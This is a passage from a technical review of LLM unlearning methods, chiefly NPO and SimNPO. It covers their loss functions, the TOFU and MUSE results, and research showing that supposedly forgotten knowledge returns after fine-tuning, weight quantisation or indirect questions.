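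But at the start of unlearning, W is 1 for every example, no matter how well the model knew the answer, so NPO's first steps are plain gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this criticism, among others, in *Simplicity Prevails*, which proposes SimNPO, a variant without a reference model.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* examines which examples the weight favours. For each forget example, it takes the dot product of the unlearning gradient and the gradient of the loss on other text. This estimates how much a step on that example will harm the rest of the model. On TOFU's 5% task, the average weight soon dropped from 1 to near 0. NPO tended to give the largest weights to examples whose removal did little harm elsewhere, so it does somewhat more than stop early. But these examples also contributed less to forgetting. Among examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the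 pattern reversed, and larger weights went to some that did a lot of damage.

### A lower bound, and the limit as β goes to zero

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, because r^β and therefore log(1 + r^β) are never negative, whereas the gradient-ascent loss, log p, has no lower bound. With β at 0.1, the NPO loss starts at 20 × log 2, or 13.9. It is 8.1 after log p has fallen by 6.9 nats and 0.13 after log p has fallen by 50 nats, so any further fall in log p can lower the loss by only another 0.13.

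The NPO loss would reach zero only if the model gave the answer a probability of exactly zero, so NPO has no natural stopping point above that. Its objective does not target the probability that a retrained model would give. If the answer's probability settles near that value, it is because the gradient has become too small to lower it further.

NPO turns into gradient ascent as β goes to zero. For a small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, and log(1 + r^β) is then approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives

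NPO loss ≈ (2/β) log 2 + log p − log p_ref

The first and last terms don't depend on the weights of the model being trained, so only log p affects the gradient. The β = 0.01 column of the table shows the same thing, since the weight is still 0.76 after a fall of 50 nats. β therefore sets how soon NPO stops training on an example. A small value risks the collapse that NPO is meant to prevent, while a large one may end training on an example before the model has forgotten it.

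### How fast the two methods diverge

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the original model far more slowly than gradient ascent does. Their theorem is about logistic regression, a model that multiplies an input x by a list of weights θ and applies the sigmoid function to get the probability of one of two labels. It uses gradient descent on n forget examples, with no retain set, and has these conditions:

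- there are no more forget examples than dimensions in the input, and no input is a combination of the others;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is at most a constant divided by n;
- the starting weights have limited length, and the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive limits;
- for NPO, the learning rate η is at most 1.

The distance from the original model is the square root of the summed squared changes in the forget examples' scores, where a score is the number that goes into the sigmoid. After t steps, the distance for gradient ascent lies between

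C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. For NPO it lies between

C₁√n log(1 + C₂ηt/n) and C₁√n log(1 + C₃ηt/n)

and grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The C's are positive constants, with different values in the two results. For NPO they also depend on β.

The proof relies on the inputs being nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one barely changes the scores of the others and each score can be analysed separately. Under gradient ascent, each step changes the score by an amount between two fixed positive limits. Under NPO, once the score has fallen by b, the step is roughly proportional to e^(−βb). If b grows at the rate c·e^(−βb), it equals (1/β) log(1 + βct) at time t, so the score falls logarithmically.

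A model with one weight shows the size of the effect. The input is 1, the starting probability is 0.5, and the learning rate and β are both 0.1. Gradient ascent lowers the score by about 99 after 1,000 steps and about 999 after 10,000, while NPO lowers it by about 29 and 53. NPO slows over-suppression but does not prevent it, since by step 1,000 it has already pushed the answer's probability down to around 2 × 10⁻¹³.

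It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Two biographies of novelists are far from orthogonal as inputs, so a step on one will change the model's predictions for the other. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. If W shrinks for all examples at once, that division partly restores the step size.

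Later work extends parts of the analysis. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that gradient ascent makes weights and gradients grow without limit in multilayer feedforward networks, which supports the part of the theorem about ascent. *IMU* (2025) gives bounds for logistic regression without the orthogonality condition. Its NPO bound is the gradient-ascent bound multiplied by a factor that depends on NPO's weights. Both are only upper bounds, so they can't establish that gradient ascent goes further.

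The theorem measures distance from the original model, but the goal of unlearning is to get close to the retrained one. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) analyses logistic regression with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. At a certain balance between the two terms, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the original model's distance from the retrained one also goes to zero, but the unlearned model's distance from it goes to infinity. In that case it would have been better to leave the model alone. The result concerns ascent, not NPO, but it suggests that slow divergence is a real advantage, because a method that barely moves the model can't do that much harm.

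### The synthetic experiment

Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on a small classification problem where retraining is easy. They generated 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, each with 16 random inputs, and labelled the two sets by opposite rules. The classifier turned the inputs into 128 fixed random features and learned one weight for each. The theorem does not cover this setup, because there are more forget examples than weights and the features, which are never negative, are far from orthogonal. The experiment is therefore a modest test of whether the theorem's prediction holds more widely.

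They measured forget distance and retain distance, which are the KL divergences between the retrained model's predictions and the unlearned model's on the forget set and the retain set. In the main version, the inputs of the two sets centred on different points. The original model started with a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02, so its predictions were far from the retrained model's on the forget set but close to them on the retain set.

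Every method brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps, except training on random labels for the forget set, the equivalent here of "I don't know". The retain distance kept climbing with gradient ascent, even with a retain loss, but rose slowly and levelled off with NPO or DPO plus a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss gave the best trade-off between the two distances, and among the methods that did not use the retain set, NPO beat gradient ascent. In a second version, in which the forget and retain sets had the same distribution of inputs, NPO with a retain loss again came closest to the retrained model.

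Zhang and colleagues also ran NPO with values of β from 0.01 to 1. As the formula predicts, NPO's path came closer to that of gradient ascent as β decreased. They tuned the learning rate for every method, and β for NPO and DPO. The best β for NPO was 1 in the first version and 10 in the second. Lee and colleagues later used a much smaller value, 0.1, in the MUSE benchmark and cited the NPO and DPO papers for it.

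### Forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU

The main experiments used TOFU and Llama-2-7B-chat. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 methods: gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone, with a retain loss, or with a KL penalty; training on "I don't know" with a retain loss; and two versions of KTO, a preference method that does not require paired answers. For DPO, the preferred answer was a variant of "I don't know". Each run made ten passes through the forget set, or 12 steps on the 1% task and 120 on the 10% task. The results are averages over five runs.

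The threshold for forget quality was the usual one, a p-value above 0.05. On the 1% task, some of the older methods reached this threshold, while the three NPO variants came close to a perfect score and kept competitive utility. On the 5% task, only NPO methods reached it. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving utility well.

The threshold is stricter on the larger tasks. Zhang and colleagues used up to 300 questions for these scores, so by TOFU's formula a model passes the 10% task only if its gap D from the retrained model is below about 0.11. On the 1% task, which has 40 questions, a gap of up to 0.30 passes. This makes the near-perfect scores at 1% less impressive than they look and the pass at 10% more impressive.

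Zhang and colleagues plotted each method in their main comparison at the pass where its forget quality peaked. Someone without a retrained model couldn't find that peak, so stability matters as much as the best score. Gradient ascent reached its highest forget quality on the 1% task at the sixth step, then deteriorated sharply. The best stopping point varied between tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern. NPO's forget quality rose to a plateau after several passes and stayed there, which is probably its greatest practical advantage over gradient ascent.

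One sample question from the forget set asks about the occupations of the parents of Ji-Yeon Park, an invented author whose father was an occupational therapist and whose mother was a meteorologist. NPO with a retain loss answered that they were a blacksmith and a midwife. Gradient ascent repeated the fragment "narr", with or without the retain loss. DPO with a retain loss refused to answer, but it also refused to name the first president of the United States. A retrained model would probably invent an answer too, so NPO's invented answer is closer to the goal than an honest "I don't know" would be. For someone using the chatbot, though, the invented answer may well be worse.

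Zhang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between each model's predictions on the forget set and the original model's. It grew very large with gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level with NPO. They conclude that a larger divergence isn't necessarily better, although some earlier methods had maximised it. A model that writes gibberish is very far from the original model, but it is also about as far from the retrained model.

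### What the retain loss adds

Adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set gives

total loss = NPO loss + λ × retain loss

where λ is the weight of the retain term. In the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 5. Utility rose steadily with λ, as one would expect. More surprisingly, forget quality also improved as λ went from 0 to 2, and then declined by the time λ reached 5.

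Their explanation is that the two terms act on different parts of an answer. The retain loss preserves the form of answers about authors, while NPO removes particular facts. The model then writes sentences of the right kind with the wrong details, as a retrained model does. TOFU's measure of forgetting fits this explanation, because a model that has lost the form will give odd probabilities to both right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios won't match the retrained model's. When λ is too large, the NPO term probably has too little influence to remove the facts.

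Zhang and colleagues call this a conjecture and didn't test it separately. If it's right, the retain loss improves forgetting only when forgetting is defined as similarity to a retrained model. Someone who wanted the model to lose as much knowledge of the forget set as possible would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

The KL-regularised variant, NPO-KL, replaces the retain loss with a KL penalty on the retain set, which trains the model to keep its original predictions there, including its mistakes. Evidence on which version is better is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' 10% task, the retain loss performed better. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* recommends the KL penalty as the default because its gradient protected other knowledge more strongly, but NPO-KL did poorly in the paper's own benchmark. On the standard Llama-2-7B model, forget quality was about 0.27 on the 1% task,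 0.00005 on the 5% task and 0.000005 on the 10% task. Utility fell from 0.63 to 0.53 on the 5% task and 0.51 on the 10% task.

These runs made five passes instead of ten, set β to 0.5 and chose their settings by a different procedure, so they don't refute the original results, but they do show that NPO's scores depend heavily on its setup. *REVS* (2024), which applied NPO-KL to single sensitive tokens in social security numbers and email addresses, provides further evidence of this. Its search over settings for two models ended with KL weights of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000 in the four cases, and with a β of 100 in three of them and 0.1 in the fourth. With β at 100, W falls to about 0.01 once a token has lost 5% of its original probability. These values would have been hard to guess beforehand, so a comparison that uses NPO with one fixed setting may reveal little about what the method can do.

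### From 20% to 90%

Zhang and colleagues went on to larger shares of TOFU, with these results for NPO plus a retain loss:

| Share forgotten | Retain-loss weight λ | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 1 | above 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 | about 0.001 |
| 50% | 5 | above 0.05 |
| 90% | 12 | above 0.05 |

At 20% and 30%, no other method passed. At 50%, NPO with the standard weight failed but did far better than the others. Raising the weight, λ, to 5 brought it above the threshold, and with λ at 12 it also passed at 90%. Utility was above 0.55 in both tuned runs.

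The last two rows don't show how well gradient ascent could have done with the same tuning, because Zhang and colleagues tuned λ for NPO but left it at 1 for ascent. If they chose λ by forget quality, they also needed the retrained model, which a developer with a real deletion request doesn't have. The best λ for one task also isn't a guide to another, since a λ of 5 had made forgetting worse at 10%.

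Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality on only 20 authors, even when the model had to forget 100 or 180. The truth ratio behind this score requires paraphrased and wrong answers, which TOFU's public data includes only for the 20 authors in the standard 10% task, and the team didn't want to write new ones that might differ in style. These 20 are a reasonable sample if NPO affects all the authors alike, but most of the forgetting is left unmeasured.

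The 90% task is also an odd kind of unlearning. Only 20 authors remain in the retain set, and the loss on them is weighted twelve times as heavily as the NPO loss, so much of the training must be relearning those 20 authors. The task is a useful stress test of whether the model collapses, but in practice developers would rarely be asked to delete 90% of what a model learned in fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues' MUSE benchmark soon produced less favourable results on real text. NPO was among the most effective methods at stopping the model from reciting news articles and the Harry Potter books and from answering questions about them. But the model's utility dropped sharply, and the privacy test often still detected that it had trained on the forget set. NPO also handled larger forget sets and successive requests poorly. TOFU's forget set has at most about 0.15 million tokens, while MUSE's begin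 at around 0.8 million, so the stability that Zhang and colleagues found may not extend to deletions of that size.

### Outputs and weights

All of these experiments compare outputs, which is the right measurement for Zhang and colleagues' aim of making a model behave like a retrained one. They didn't examine the models' activations or fine-tune the unlearned models to see whether the facts returned, and they left adversarial prompts to future work. Their results therefore can't show whether the facts were removed or only suppressed.

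The loss gives some reason to expect suppression. It depends only on the output probability of the forget answer, and W shrinks as soon as that probability falls, whatever caused the fall. If a few changes in the last layers are enough to make the correct year unlikely, the gradient then does very little to remove knowledge of it from the earlier layers.

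## Tests that found forgotten knowledge still present, 2024 to 2026

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP score only outputs, so a model that has lost a fact and one that only withholds it can get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers change something that should make no difference to a model without the knowledge. They fine-tune it on other facts, store its weights less precisely, alter the input slightly, or ask a question that needs the fact only as a step. If the forgotten answers come back, the weights probably still encoded them. This reasoning needs a control, because a model that never knew the answers has to fail under the same treatment. (Probes and the logit lens look for the knowledge in the activations instead, and have problems of their own.)

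### Relearning tests and leakage

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how quickly the model regains what it forgot. The simplest version trains on the forget set itself. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports such a test on TOFU. Models unlearned with NPO, gradient ascent or "I don't know" answers recovered rapidly, while the retrained model took longer because it was learning the facts for the first time.

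But fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the answers again, so only the speed is evidence, and speed can have other causes. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares associations that a model had learned and lost with others it had never learned. The lost ones returned faster in every run. However, the model had also practised answering those particular questions, and this familiarity may explain some of the head start. (The experiment is about models that overwrite old facts while learning new ones, not about NPO.)

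Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by never training on the facts they test. Under their strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, meaning that the weights reveal nothing about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes the year, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that would have resulted if it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead.

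Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess each other.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

If unlearning has only trained the model to avoid a certain kind of question, training on T should also undo the avoidance for V. If unlearning has removed the facts in V, training on T can't restore them, because the fact that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help to date the release of Pac-Man.

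The facts in T and V have to be independent. If T included the statement that a novelist published her first book in 1962, aged 30, and V asked for her year of birth, a model could work out the answer without having kept it. Independence also allows much heavier retraining, with less risk than in other relearning tests. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 questions for up to six passes and tested on 157 others. As a check, they gave the same training to a model that had not previously been trained on one of their data sets, which listed invented people with random years of birth. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

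### What came back, and for which methods

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The model had to learn the invented birthdays by fine-tuning. It already knew the other three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, the answers to MMLU questions in categories that share little information, and the answers to a filtered set of WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

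The experiment tested three main methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. It did not test NPO. Like gradient difference, NPO lowers the probability of the forget answers, so a similar result would not be surprising, but this experiment doesn't show it.

For the main comparison, they chose settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They then calculated

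recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on V after retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because some answers can be guessed correctly. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is 83% of the original's margin over guessing. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither issue changes the conclusion that most of the information was still in the weights.

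When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the event years, so the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the failure. To create a case in which they knew the facts were hidden, they taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

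After ordinary unlearning of the whole network, the recovery rate for the birthdays was still high with RMU, but it was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays would have done about as well, so the test found little sign that they remained in the network after those two methods. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery in these cases too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared several times with different birthdays, and correcting this changed the result.

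The 88% figure therefore applies only to facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, in ways that are easy to reverse. If so, TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. But they tried only one data set of this kind.

The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might leave V hidden. A model that forgot less also has less to recover, which can skew comparisons between methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), whose data include the event years, therefore compares methods at points where their accuracy before retraining is nearly the same.

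### Related text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also kept the answers out of the retraining data, but they chose text related to what the model had forgotten. On TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about the authors' other books and asked for one title that the fine-tuning text never mentioned. One unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" as a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After fine-tuning, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". The success rate was above 70% after light unlearning and fell with longer unlearning.

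Hu and colleagues did include NPO in their test of verbatim text. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and asked the model to complete 15 passages from it. They measured overlap with the real text using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.84 and the NPO model 0.03. After fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, the NPO model scored 0.72. The model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 0.19 to 0.78 after the same fine-tuning. Fifteen passages is a small sample, but the model could not have reconstructed the excerpt's sentences from facts about the characters, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

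Deeb and Roger, as well as Hu and colleagues, ran relearning tests on hazardous knowledge and found that unlearning had suppressed much of it without removing it.

Hu and colleagues tested what makes recovery possible by training a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, "Mark" came back in every test. With three occurrences it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. In a further comparison of retraining texts, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. This experiment did not compare unlearning methods.

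### Sentence structure and shared topic

A list of women's names resembles the forgotten lists in both form and subject, so the experiment can't show which similarity mattered. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, had concluded that topic was decisive, because more knowledge came back when the retraining text was closer in subject to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of related text were larger, so one pass through them took more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, and BLUR measured it only at the end of a pass. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery from each, testing models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO with and without a KL penalty. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions,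 even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as related text did.

They then separated topic from form on TOFU. The target questions asked for an invented author's full name, for example that of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another:

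similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the other questions about the same authors had an average of 0.23.

The similarly worded questions restored more names than the questions about the same authors did with all three methods tested: NPO, gradient ascent and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they contained the missing names. SCRUB trains the model to imitate the original model on the retain set and to depart from it on the forget set. It suppressed the names soonest, but the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

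Yoon and colleagues trace this to the words that unlearning suppresses. An answer such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is mostly a template that recurs across the forget set. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the template than on the name. Retraining on the same template with other names then let the model produce the forgotten name again. NPO may be especially prone to this, because its weight W shrinks once the opening words are unlikely, even if the name would still be likely to follow them.

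An experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this explanation. When they reworded the forget questions in many different ways before applying gradient ascent, the template and the name lost probability at similar rates. After 50 steps of unlearning, the similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back.

The evidence that form matters is good for TOFU's repetitive questions and weaker elsewhere. In the TOFU comparison, the two retraining sets also differ in task, because only one asks for a name. For BLUR's Harry Potter texts, the similarity scores are all between 0.18 and 0.19, too close to explain much. Still, the finding helps explain why Deeb and Roger's test works on MMLU questions, where T and V cover different subjects but share the multiple-choice format.

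### Rounding the weights

In a relearning test, the new training may have supplied the answer, an objection that critics have since developed. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, avoids this problem because simple rounding uses no data and so can't teach the model anything.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded unlearned models to four bits and tested them on MUSE. These are the recitation scores:

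| Model | Harry Potter, full precision | Harry Potter, 4 bits | News, full precision | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 16.6 | 34.1 |

The retrained model is the control, and rounding its weights does not make it recite more. The model unlearned using NPO with a retain loss recites almost none of the Harry Potter text before rounding, but afterwards it recites most of what the rounded original model can. The model unlearned using gradient ascent alone still recites nothing after rounding, but only because the unlearning destroyed it.

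Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods that protect utility kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. The 83% is measured relative to the original model, also rounded. On the same scale, the retrained model that serves as a control scores 16% for reciting the Harry Potter text and 54% for reciting the news, so the recovery is much clearer for the novels than for the news articles.

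This happens because unlearning moves the weights so little. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, four-bit rounding allows values 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.22, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the allowed values are 0.00625 apart, so the two weights remain different, and eight-bit rounding did leave the scores close to those at full precision. The changes are small partly because researchers choose low learning rates to avoid collapse. MUSE's learning rate peaks at 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B.

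Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the learning rate and training only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. For NPO with a retain loss, this lowered recitation of Harry Potter after four-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0, but it also lowered utility from 53.2 to 43.2. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured the weight changes directly and found that typical changes were too small to cross a rounding threshold. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeated the MUSE test with several NPO variants and again found that four-bit rounding changed the results most.

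Some updates disappear even earlier, during unlearning itself. Training often stores weights in a 16-bit format, where an update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring storable numbers has no effect. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) examines this in three layers of a model trained with NPO and a retain term. With ordinary rounding, only 25% of the weights changed, all of them smaller than about 0.001, and there was no measurable forgetting. Rounding up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average, changed 88% of the weights. Accuracy on the forget questions was then 3.8 percentage points lower than with ordinary rounding, and still 3.1 points lower after conversion to four bits.

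Rounding does not always restore forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that, like RMU, changes a model's internal representations, and its forgetting largely survived both eight-bit and four-bit rounding. That makes KUDA more robust to this test, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a method can pass simply by making larger changes.

### Slightly altered images

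Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, kept the model as it was and altered the forget examples. They worked with image classifiers and did not test NPO. For each forgotten image, they generate many slightly altered copies and calculate

residual knowledge = share the unlearned model labels correctly ÷ share the retrained model labels correctly

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 copies and the retrained model 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model kept something about the image, even if both models treat the unaltered version alike. (This is a narrower use of "residual knowledge" than the usual one, which covers any information about the forget set that someone can still detect or recover.)

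On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge when altered too slightly for a person to notice. The task was to forget half the images of one class. The retrained network could still learn from the other half and labelled about 90% of the forgotten images correctly, so the test measures traces of particular images, not knowledge of the class. Some of the 7% may not come from the forgotten data, because two networks retrained separately would also disagree about some altered images.

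Hsu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, approximate unlearning leaves a nonzero probability that the two models disagree near a given example, even when the method has a formal guarantee like that of certified removal. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that fills a sizeable part of it, so a small alteration is often enough to reach an input on which the models differ. The theorem covers disagreement in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the unlearned model is the one that recognises the image.

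Their experiments also show why relearning speed is hard to interpret. The network retrained without the forgotten CIFAR-10 images needed about 17 passes to learn them. A network unlearned by gradient ascent needed one, which suggests that it had kept much of what it had learned from them. A network unlearned with SCRUB had still not relearned the images after 30 passes, making it slower than the network that had never seen them. Slow relearning therefore can't be used to measure how much knowledge has been removed.

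### Questions that need more than one step

A more natural variation for a language model is to ask a question whose answer depends on the forgotten fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions from general knowledge and the Harry Potter books. For example, if a model is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

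This question chains two facts. The benchmark's five other types apply a general rule to a case, carry a property over to another name for the same thing, find what meets several conditions, eliminate alternatives, or reason backwards from a consequence that is false. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models and measured the share of the original accuracy that each model lost. These are some of the results for NPO, in per cent:

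| Question type | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 28.4 | 58.9 |
| Chain of two facts | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.9 |
| Elimination | 31.4 | 4.7 | 15.9 |
| Backwards from a false consequence | 26.8 | 51.9 | 41.8 |

NPO reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 28.4% on direct questions but only 4.7% on elimination questions. Gradient ascent and a method that subtracts a set of weight changes from the model also did little to reduce accuracy on elimination questions. Two methods that target particular tokens were mostly weaker on other types of indirect question, which the model sometimes answered better after unlearning than before. No single type of indirect question exposes the weaknesses of every method.

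Some of the apparent leakage may come from the questions. A model that never knew Louis Joseph's nationality could guess Europe from his name, and an elimination question that rules out all the alternatives may reveal the answer. The benchmark compares each unlearned model with the original and has no retrained model for measuring how often such guesses succeed. A low score is therefore good evidence that a user could still get the answer, but weaker evidence that the model kept the particular fact.

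Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers to questions that each model failed after unlearning. Sampling several answers instead of taking the most likely one recovered 30% to 59% of the correct answers from the NPO models, though repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. Quantising the NPO models recovered 80% to 87%, for both direct and multi-step questions. With RMU, quantisation recovered 18% to 29% on the two Qwen models and 59% to 76% on Llama.

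## Changes to the training objective after NPO, 2024 to 2026

Most revisions of NPO aim to improve scores on benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE. Others try to stop forgotten answers from returning when someone fine-tunes the model. A method can achieve either goal even if the knowledge remains in the weights.

### SimNPO: no reference model

NPO measures how far an answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began. SimNPO looks only at how likely the answer is now. For an answer of L tokens with probability p, let q be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p^(1/L). The loss is

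SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/L) log p) = (2/β) log(1 + q^β)

which is the NPO loss with q in place of the ratio r. Fan and colleagues took the idea from SimPO, a method that changes DPO in the same way. Their full formula has an extra margin, γ, which they normally set to zero because higher values reduced utility.

They mainly criticise NPO for distributing unlearning badly across easy and hard examples. Suppose the model originally gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0005. With β at 0.1, NPO's weight on each is still 0.67 after both have become a thousand times less likely. The answer the model knew well has then only fallen to 0.0005, where the barely known one started, while NPO has pushed the barely known one far lower for no benefit.

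To test this, Fan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on only half of the forget set from TOFU's 5% task, then made it unlearn both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the untrained half and 0.00 on the trained half. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's lower score on the trained half to the smaller weights it gives well-learned answers, but those weights are 1 for every answer at the start of unlearning. A likelier reason is that well-learned answers start with a higher probability, which has to drop further.

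NPO also forgets long answers better than short ones, with a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. A long answer contributes more tokens to the gradient, so NPO lowers its average token probability in fewer steps. SimNPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. In Fan and colleagues' approximate analysis, this makes the number of steps the same for all answers.

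They also object that because NPO's weights all start near 1, it has no smoothing in the early steps, when it lost more utility than SimNPO did. SimNPO multiplies the gradient of log p by

2q^β / (1 + q^β) × 1/L

With β at 2.5, a ten-token answer starts with a weight of 0.087 if its tokens have an average probability of 0.9, and 0.0006 if the average is 0.1. From the first step, training therefore concentrates on answers to which the model assigns high probability.

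| Test | NPO | SimNPO | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 (retrained) |
| TOFU 5%, utility | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 (retrained) |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1 (retrained) |
| TOFU 10%, utility | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 (original) |
| MUSE news, knowledge of forget set | 56.9 | 44.8 | 33.3 (retrained) |
| MUSE news, utility | 37.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 (retrained) |
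| MUSE books, utility | 23.7 | 48.3 | 74.5 (retrained) |
| WMDP biology, accuracy | 26% | 26% | 65% (original) |
| MMLU after WMDP unlearning | 44% | 48% | 59% (original) |

The gains in forget quality look smaller when measured as gaps from the retrained model. On the 200 questions of the 5% task, p-values of 0.79 and 0.99 correspond to gaps of about 0.07 and 0.06 under TOFU's formula. The improvement in utility on the Harry Potter books is more impressive.

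Fan and colleagues also retrained the models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO on a fifth of the forget set. SimNPO's forget quality fell more slowly than NPO's, including when they retrained on only the shortest answers. Because this compares two unlearned models, it doesn't show whether a SimNPO model relearns the facts as slowly as a model never trained on them would learn them.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that, without a reference model, nothing in the SimNPO loss limits how far the model moves from the original, and reports a severe drop in utility even with a retain loss. The MMLU scores above also suggest that SimNPO reduces utility, although NPO's scores are worse.

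### Sparing the ordinary words

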